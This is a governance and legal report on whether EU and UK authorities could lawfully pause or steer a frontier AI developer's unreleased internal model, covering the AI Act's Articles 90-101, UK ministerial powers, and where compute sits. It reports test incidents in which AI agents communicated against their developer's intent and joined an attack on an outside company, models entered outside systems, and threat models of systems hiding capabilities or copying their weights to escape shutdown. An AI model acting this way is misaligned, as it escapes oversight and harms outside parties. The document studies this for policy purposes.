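# Emergency Powers over Frontier AI in the European Union and the United Kingdom

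## The question and the legal background

Emergency powers let public authorities act faster or go further than ordinary law allows, usually for a limited time and in response to a serious danger. Governments have used them in wars, epidemics, floods and fuel shortages. The European Union (EU), its member states and the United Kingdom all have such powers, and some of these powers may apply to companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The difficult question is whether any European or British authority could lawfully pause or steer a company's research on a model it has not released.

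A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UK government's 2024 definition of frontier AI, which *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) quotes, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the models it covers change as the technology improves. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Internal research means training, testing and using a model inside the company, whether or not the developer later releases it.

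### Why act before there is a product

Most product law takes effect when a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that the duties in much of today's AI regulation also begin at market entry, on the assumption that the risks come from outside use. They point out that some other dangerous fields work differently. American nuclear plants have inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before they start testing.

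The assumption fits badly with how frontier developers now work, because their own staff use the most capable models long before any customer does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 working days of work for every human working day in the company's research organisation.

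People still choose the research questions at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. Still, models already do much of the engineering that produces the next models. The end point of that trend would be a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

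A model in internal use can also carry more risk than the same model on sale. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and Kwon and Casper note that a company may let an internal system rewrite code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Regulators may not know to ask about an internal model, because it generates none of the user reports, press coverage and independent tests that a released model does. For this reason, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of their internal models.

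The danger at issue is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate describes two ways this could happen. People may gradually stop supervising systems that work too fast or too opaquely to follow, or a system may actively undermine its supervisors, for instance by hiding what it can do. The briefing reported that experts agreed the systems of the time could not undermine human control, though some of the necessary capabilities were improving.

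In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). That summer, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. All of these incidents happened during testing, and no customers were involved.

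The argument for acting on a warning is that the harm that might follow would be hard to undo. If a model had copied its weights to computers elsewhere, it could keep running after its developer switched off the original. Time would also be short. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, recommends that governments draft arrangements in advance so that decision-makers do not have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has asked for strong legal powers to direct AI companies during an acute incident, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. The British government has begun to plan. It commissioned *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect and contain such incidents. A minister, Jarvis, told Parliament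 that the official register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A halt could also do harm. The warning that prompts it is a forecast and may be wrong. OpenAI expects automated researchers to help with safety work too, so a halt could delay that work as well as the danger. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a pause, but cautions that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. The weight these objections deserve depends on the facts of the emergency. Whether an authority has the power to act at all is a separate question, on which the EU and the UK start from nearly opposite positions.

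### The EU: powers that the treaties confer

The EU has only the powers that its member states gave it by treaty. This is the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (*Common Provisions*), and all other powers stay with the member states. Under Article 4, national security is "the sole responsibility of each Member State" (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*).

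However serious a danger is, the EU can act on it only with a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that entitles it to adopt the measure in question. The measure must cite that article. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law*, an official summary, adds that the legal basis must correspond to the field in which the institutions are acting. An official who wanted to stop a training run would therefore have to find a treaty article, or an existing EU law based on one, that covers such an order. Where the EU shares power over a field with its member states, it must also show that they could not achieve the aim well enough on their own.

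Normally, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, proposes a new EU law, and both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, must adopt it. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) sets no deadline for the first reading. Parliament and the Council can finish quickly if they agree. If they do not, Parliament has three months for its second reading, the Council has another three to respond to any amendments, and a conciliation stage may follow.

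An authority that needs to act quickly would rather use an existing law. An implementing act is a decision by the Commission or the Council that puts an existing EU law into effect, and that law limits what the act can do. The Commission usually adopts the act, after submitting a draft to a committee of national representatives, and the Council does so only in special cases. An implementing act may be a decision that binds a single named company. Such a decision takes effect as soon as the company receives notice of it, without having to be published first. The company can then ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul it.

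Member states do most of the work of carrying out EU law. Even when the Commission fines a company, it collects the fine through the civil procedure of the country where it seeks payment. So an EU order to a laboratory in Paris could depend on French authorities in practice, whatever its legal basis.

### The UK: a sovereign Parliament and limited ministers

In the UK, the starting point is parliamentary sovereignty. UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority* describes Parliament as the supreme legal authority, able to create or end any law, whose legislation the courts generally cannot overrule. Parliament does not need a treaty article to authorise it to act, and it could pass an Act ordering one named company to stop training one named model.

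Ministers are in a much weaker position. The leading modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017), which concerned whether the government could begin the country's departure from the EU without an Act of Parliament. *Miller Supreme Court Case Summary* (Craig, 2017) traces the reasoning to the seventeenth-century Case of Proclamations. The King could not change the law of the land by announcement, so ministers, who now exercise the Crown's powers, cannot either. Without a statute, they must rely mainly on the royal prerogative, a set of old Crown powers that includes making treaties. A statute can remove a prerogative power, and the courts can review the use of most of them, as the Commons Library's *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (2023) explains.

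Civil servants used to cite a broader theory, the "Ram doctrine", which held roughly that a minister may do anything a private person may do unless a statute forbids it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee rejected that description as inaccurate in *The pre-emption of Parliament*. The theory would not help much here anyway, because a private person can ask or pay a company to stop its research but cannot order it to. Ordering a private firm to stop lawful work changes the firm's legal rights, and a minister needs a statute to do that.

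The statute need not spell out the order itself. British lawyers distinguish primary legislation, the Acts that Parliament passes, from secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. For example, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations, which are secondary legislation. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes these regulations as a last resort in the most serious emergencies. Secondary legislation and EU implementing acts both depend on a parent law, and a court can strike down either if it exceeds what that law permits.

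The two systems differ most when no existing law fits. The UK Parliament can pass a new Act on any subject, while the EU's legislature can legislate only where a treaty article allows it. The EU has had an AI Act since 2024. The House of Lords Library found in January 2026 that the UK had no legislation specific to AI, so British ministers would have to start from statutes that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

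### Two kinds of order and one test case

In this report, a *halt order* is a legal order to temporarily stop training or using a model, and a *steering order* is a legal order to do something specific, such as admit inspectors or carry out safety tests. OpenAI has already voluntarily done things similar to what each order would require.

After OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it confined work on one model, Astra, to more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent the following week, but its teams shifted work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. An order to halt a single named model might also shift work to other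 models, so its wording would matter a great deal.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, at the company's invitation, studying the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. A steering order could make access compulsory, but inspectors would still have to interpret what they found.

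The test case for both orders is an invented frontier developer with an American owner. It has researchers in London and Paris, a training cluster (a large group of linked chips) in an EU country, and a data centre in the UK. Customers in both markets can buy its older models. Its newest model is unreleased and used only by staff, and it now does most of the company's research engineering. Evaluators who have tested it warn that the next version may escape human control. Nobody has been harmed. The authorities want the company to stop training and internal use for 60 days and to admit inspectors on site.

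The company sells its older models in both markets, but the dangerous model is not for sale in either. Its staff and machines are in different countries, so an order that binds the Paris office may leave the British data centre running, and the American parent may hold a copy of the weights that neither an EU nor a UK order reaches. Some laws require damage, or at least an imminent threat of it, and here there is only a professional opinion about a model that does not exist yet. Sixty days would also be a real burden. By Anthropic's account, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, so the company would lose about half a doubling period while its competitors carried on.

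Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. An order with legal force needs somewhat more than that. Five questions apply to every power, under the law in force in December 2026:

1. What is the trigger? A law may require actual harm, a threat, a shortage, a product on the market or a change of ownership, and the evaluators' warning either meets that condition or does not.
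2. Who decides? It may be a single minister, the Commission, a majority of national governments in the Council, or a regulator.
3. What can the decision-maker order? A power to withdraw a product from sale may not include a power to stop research, and a power to demand documents may not include one to send inspectors through the door.
4. How fast can the order take effect? An ordinary EU law could spend longer in Parliament's second reading alone than the 60 days that the authorities want.
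5. Who can review the order and overturn it? A parliament may have to approve it within days, or a court may suspend or annul it, often by asking whether it is proportionate: whether it serves a legitimate aim, is suited to that aim, goes no further than needed and strikes a fair balance.

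## Frontier AI research and computing located in the EU and the UK

A European authority can halt or steer a frontier developer only by acting on something within its reach. It can send inspectors to the developer's premises, tell staff to stop work, make a data centre end a training run, or keep the company's products from European customers. London has a great many frontier researchers, but Europe as a whole has relatively few of the chips, and American companies control many of those.

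### Laboratories and staff

The largest research site is Google DeepMind's in London. DeepMind began there as an independent company, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its laboratory in California. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* put DeepMind's UK workforce at around 2,000 in February 2026. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives a lower figure of 1,200 for the London employees a proposed union would represent. In November, Google announced a plan to buy 6 Pancras Square in King's Cross, according to Alessi's *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (2026).

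However, the people who direct the work have been leaving. In August 2026 Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to California that year, in charge of its AI research and operations. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stayed in London but gave up daily management to focus on vision and strategy. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), many of the leaders responsible for Gemini, Google's main model, now work in one place. Google says London remains an important hub, and its staff of over a thousand there supports that. But an order served in London might not reach the managers who decide what Gemini's next training run will be.

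The other American developers have much smaller offices. OpenAI had around 30 researchers in London in February, when it promised to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* puts its total London staff at around 200, including customer support, policy and sales, and says the new office will hold 544. In ITPro's *'A huge vote of confidence'*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, credits London staff with a key role in GPT-5.2, one of its earlier models, and in Codex, its programming tool.

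City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reports that Anthropic has more than 200 people in London and has taken an office for up to 800. About 60 of its London staff are AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026), so an order sending all staff home would also stop safety research. Meta is in the same part of the city, and inspectors could walk between the two companies.

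The best-known developer in the EU is Mistral AI, a French company with its head office in Paris. An order against Mistral would bind the parent company, while an order against an American developer's Paris office might bind only a subsidiary. Meta has had an AI laboratory in Paris since 2015. Anthropic describes its Zurich office as research-focused, but Switzerland is outside both the EU and the UK. OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for more office space in Dublin at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). But Anthropic announced its new Dublin jobs as part of a sales expansion, so inspectors there might find few researchers.

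### Chips and data centres

The UK hosts around 4 percent of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate Oxford researchers gave in evidence to Parliament in July 2026. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) summarises their evidence.

The public figures for the EU count AI data centres supported by the EU and national governments. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) describes a network of 19 of these "AI factories" from Finland to Spain. The count excludes cloud companies' commercial data centres, so it does not show the EU's share of world compute.

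The EU plans to add seven sites, which it calls AI gigafactories, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Each must hold three to four times as many top chips as Europe's most powerful AI factories, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Together, these requirements suggest that today's largest public sites have roughly 25,000 to 33,000 chips.

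JUPITER, a public EU supercomputer in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world. A second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The University of Bristol runs the British counterpart, Isambard-AI. Governments have the most control over machines like these, but the users are largely scientists and smaller companies, so switching off all the machines would barely affect an American developer's internal research.

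Few frontier training runs seem to take place in Europe. The Oxford researchers told Parliament that companies overwhelmingly develop and host frontier models outside the UK. A European Commission report of June 2026, which Associated Press quotes, describes European providers as "struggling to work at the frontier" and finds that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* reports that OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main British data-centre project, because of energy costs and regulatory hurdles, although talks with its partner Nscale continued. OpenAI is therefore adding researchers in London who may be using computers overseas.

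In June 2026 the UK government announced a £400 million plan to buy compute under national control, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Britain bets billions on sovereign AI as London Tech Week opens*. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists private pledges from the same week: the cloud company Nebius committed about £1.7 billion to bring its UK capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027, and BT and Nscale are building data centres at three existing BT sites. The government also speeds up planning decisions and grid connections for data centres in designated "AI growth zones", the first of which is Culham in Oxfordshire.

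The gigafactories could make a bigger difference, since 100,000 chips is enough for serious training, but they are a long way off. The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, with €10 billion of public money on offer and another €20 billion hoped for from private investors. Only about €1 billion of it was firm at that point, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026). Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that nobody had bid by October and that the EU extended the deadline to 3 December. In November the EU moved the deadline for one of the two lots again, to 4 February 2027, to give national governments time to commit funds. The Commission still wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

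The EU's AI gigafactories will receive public money but will not be public facilities. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", and the EU and its members will buy computing time as customers. A single gigafactory may also span several countries. Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda want to run one across sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. If a national authority ordered one of those sites to stop a training run, the operator might be able to continue it at the other three.

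Google alone has pledged to spend up to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, about six times the whole gigafactory budget that the EU hopes to raise over several years.

### Who controls the servers

According to the Oxford researchers, the UK has sovereign control over around 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute, about one fortieth of the AI compute located in the country. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and operate it through a *control plane*, the software that controls who can use which server and starts and stops their work. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that if those companies or their governments restricted access, "the physical servers in UK data centres could become unusable."

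This evidence is about keeping access to AI, and a halt order has the opposite purpose. British law applies to a foreign-owned data centre in Britain, so 0.1 percent is not the share of compute that a British order could stop. An operator with British staff, property and customers has strong reasons to obey. If it refused, an authority with the right legal power could have the electricity cut off, at the price of stopping every other customer's work in the building. (The duties of UK data centres, and a proposed power to shut them down, are a separate matter of law.)

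A steering order depends far more on the control plane. Inspectors who want to run safety tests on an unreleased model need accounts, passwords and working software, and the people who can provide them may be in California. Cutting the power would stop the chips but would not help the inspectors run their tests. Remote control also helps a company that wants to act before an order is enforced, because its engineers abroad could copy the weights out of a European data centre before officials arrived. Export controls might forbid such a transfer.

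A server's location matters most when a government wants to halt the AI work running on it, while directing that work depends mostly on who controls the server. The UK is better placed to stop AI work on its territory than to direct it.

### Access to the market

A developer that keeps its researchers and chips in America may still want to sell in Europe. The AI Act gives the EU powers over models on its market, and a company might agree to pause an unreleased model to protect sales of its older ones. How well this pressure would work depends on how much developers value access to the European market.

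*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

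The study attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law as it applies to training with personal data. It calls these attributions tentative because companies seldom publish their full reasons. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period covered by the data.

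These numbers show that developers will leave the European market for a time when the rules are costly enough, but they have rarely withheld their best products. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though software developers could use the model from the first day. That wait was longer than the halt in the test case, but it happened in 2024, when Anthropic was a far smaller company with much less European revenue to lose.

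Delays have also become rarer. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites the 7 percent figure as a sign that regulation "is already delaying British access to frontier models". The study behind that figure found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

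Mutual dependence weakens this kind of leverage. As Smith notes, Britain relies on American and Chinese models, including for finding and repairing security flaws. A government that pushed a model off its market would take it away from its own hospitals, banks and cyber defenders. Developers can also withhold what governments want. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This may have been a one-off decision, since the institute had tested an earlier Mythos model in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days before. But the institute relies on developers to volunteer their models.

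### What a halt inside Europe would stop

Suppose British and EU authorities both had the power to order the 60-day halt, and the company obeyed within their territory. The training cluster in the EU and the data centre in the UK would stop. Staff in London and Paris would stop using the unreleased model, and inspectors could enter both offices, read the test results and question the people who produced them.

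Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights during training. If one of those copies were in the United States, the American parent could resume training from it as soon as it had enough free chips. That could take a few days if the European cluster had been doing a small part of the work, or most of the 60 days if it had been doing nearly all of it. The test case gives the authorities more leverage than they would probably have in practice, because it puts a training cluster in the EU, and real frontier developers appear to do most of their training elsewhere.

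Losing its European researchers would slow the parent company less than one would expect from their number, because the model that does most of its research engineering could keep running in the United States. The company would mainly lose the judgement of its senior people in London and Paris, unless it had already moved them to California.

European authorities could influence the American operation only through market pressure, which would work only if the parent company valued its European sales more than two months of research. Otherwise the next version would still finish training in the United States, where only American authorities could order a stop.

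## The AI Act's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the trained networks that frontier developers build. The Act distinguishes these models from AI systems, which are finished tools such as chatbots and coding assistants that contain them. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

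A model's *provider* is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

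### From a first conversation to an evaluation

The AI Office prefers to start informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases they do not settle. A dialogue requires no evidence of wrongdoing and has no fixed timetable. The Act sets no fine for declining one, although a formal request may follow.

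The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can also warn the AI Office by sending it a "qualified alert". An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It must explain its reasons, but it does not have to show that anyone has suffered harm or broken the law. The evaluators in the test case could take their warning to the panel, and this is the only point in the Act where an expert forecast is enough to start the formal process. Neither the panel nor the Commission has a deadline. Before using its powers in response to an alert, the Commission must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board,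 which represents the member states.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that a provider must keep anyway, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this power as the foundation of the others, because the AI Office cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its duties without reliable information.

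Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the Board, if the documents leave compliance in doubt or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. An investigation of systemic risks does not require suspicion of a breach. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specify how deep this access can go. It can include the model weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications, which would save time in an emergency. The provider can object in writing if it doubts an expert's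 independence. The Commission sets the time limit for access in each decision, and the rules prescribe no minimum.

An evaluation under Article 92 comes close to a steering order, but the Act's powers over models do not include a right to enter an office or a data centre. Evaluators would depend on the provider for access, and the main sanction for refusing would be a fine.

### What the Commission can request under Article 93

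Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate".

The Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54. These cover technical documentation, copyright, a public summary of the training data and, for providers based outside the EU, a representative in the EU. They do not cover safety, and this part of Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk.

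The Commission can also request mitigation measures, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A private evaluator's warning does not meet that condition, however well founded, so the AI Office would have to run its own evaluation or appoint experts to run one. Article 93 does not define mitigation measures or tie them to the market, so its wording could cover a pause in training.

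Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Restriction can apply before or after release. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall takes a product back from those who already have it, or disables it. The article sets no separate condition for these measures and does not require an evaluation first. But all of them concern the supply of the model to other people.

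A provider that fails to comply with a requested measure risks a fine, so a "request" is more than advice. Descriptions of the power vary for this reason. Christoph writes that the AI Office can "require" a provider to act, while the AI Office writes of "requiring" mitigation and "requesting" a withdrawal. The Commission cannot carry out the measure itself, for example by switching off a server or deleting a model.

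Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. A provider could, for example, offer a 60-day pause. This route depends on the provider's consent, but it would be the simplest way to get a halt under the Act, because the provider would have little reason to challenge in court a measure it had proposed.

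Article 94 of the Act gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (the checking of products on sale). An authority must state its reasons for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

### Fines and urgent measures

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, withheld or falsified information, refused a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for withheld documents and access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all four violations. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of the turnover of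 Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. An earlier draft of the procedure rules allowed 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The provider can ask for more time and can see the Commission's file, with protection for other companies' secrets. After the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

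Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of disobedience, but only in a sentence about how to set the amount. It grants only a power to fine, so a developer that ignored a request for a 60-day halt could finish the 60 days of research before it was fined.

The procedural rules give the Commission a faster option, which is to order interim measures by decision before opening proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find a *prima facie* infringement, meaning evidence that on first examination points to a breach. The rules give only one example of an interim measure, keeping a model off the market, but they introduce it with the word "including", so other measures are possible.

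Interim measures are the only orders, as opposed to requests, that the Commission can issue in this procedure, and they could be challenged in court. The Commission made the procedural rules under two provisions of the Act, which authorise it to set arrangements for evaluations and to set arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither provision mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Parliament and the Council never granted. The Commission would reply that proceedings are pointless if the damage happens before they end. Disobeying an interim measure is also not one of the four grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to fine the provider for the underlying breach.

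The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment did not change these powers over models, the exclusions for research or the rules on systemic risk. But it added strong new powers over AI systems, which may matter for a model in internal use.

### The case that an unreleased model is outside the Act

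All these powers apply to general-purpose AI models and their providers. The central dispute for the test case is whether they cover a model that a company uses but never sells. The Court of Justice has not settled this question.

The narrow reading starts from the Act's definitions. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), confirms that the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the definition of making available as supply for distribution or use "in the course of commercial activity". On this reading, a company that lets its own engineers use a model has not supplied it to anyone.

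The definition of a general-purpose AI model narrows the Act further. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* sets out. On a literal reading, this describes the unreleased model in the test case, which does most of its developer's research engineering. If the exclusion applies, that model is not a general-purpose AI model, and Articles 90 to 93 do not apply to it.

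Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model or system reaches the market or enters service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A laboratory test in which a model accidentally breaks into an outside system fits that definition poorly. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

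The remedies also support this reading, since restriction, withdrawal and recall are suited to products and would not affect a training run. It would be odd for Parliament and the Council to list these three powers but leave a more drastic one, a ban on research, implicit in the phrase "mitigation measures". In addition, the Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. A court applying the principle of conferral, under which the EU has only the powers the Treaties give it, would hesitate to find a general power over laboratories in such a law.

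### The case that the Act already reaches it

The first argument for the broad reading is that some duties arise before a model goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers reserve their computing power in advance, so they know early that a training run will cross the threshold. The duty can therefore arise before training has finished. If a company became a provider only when its model went on sale, no one would be obliged to give this notice when it fell due.

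Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the development of a model, as well as from its sale or use. One such risk is loss of control during training, which a provider would assess too late if it waited until the model's release.

The most direct support is in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduces it in full. The argument from it has four steps:

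1. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and then sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
2. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", according to the definition in Springflod (2024). Staff in Paris who work with an internal coding agent are using a system of this kind.
3. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
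4. The next sentence of the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's questions and answers take this to mean that the exemption for internal processes does not cover such models.

So a frontier model would come under the Act as soon as staff in the EU began working with it. On the third step, the Commission's *General FAQ* similarly counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to what the company sells. A model that writes the code for a developer's commercial chatbot could meet that test even if no customer used it directly.

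If a company sells one version of a model and keeps a more capable version of the same base model for its staff, the Commission can also use its guidelines to regard both as one model that is already on the market. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Anything the same company does to the model afterwards produces the same model in law and "never a new model", in the words of Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Providers must assess risks and maintain cybersecurity throughout that life, according to the law firm Freshfields.

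The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps providers show compliance, also covers development. Its safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. Under Measure 4.2, signatories commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. They also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's guidance on submitting documents. Christoph reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed and that Meta has not.

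### How strong each reading is

Some of these sources provide only weak support. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty that is not in the articles. The guidelines do not bind providers, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 2026 amendments describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A company that breaks a promise in the Code has not necessarily broken the Act.

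The early notice under Article 52 is also compatible with a market-based trigger. The Commission's FAQ describes the duty to notify in one place as arising while a company is developing a model, and in another as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market". Under the second description, a company that intends to keep a model to itself, rather than sell it in the EU, need not notify at all.

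The narrow reading has its own weakness, because research on a model differs from work done by a model. The research exclusion makes sense for a prototype that engineers are still testing, but fits less well once the prototype does most of the company's engineering. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a model that also maintains the company's commercial software has another purpose. Article 2(6) has a similar limit.

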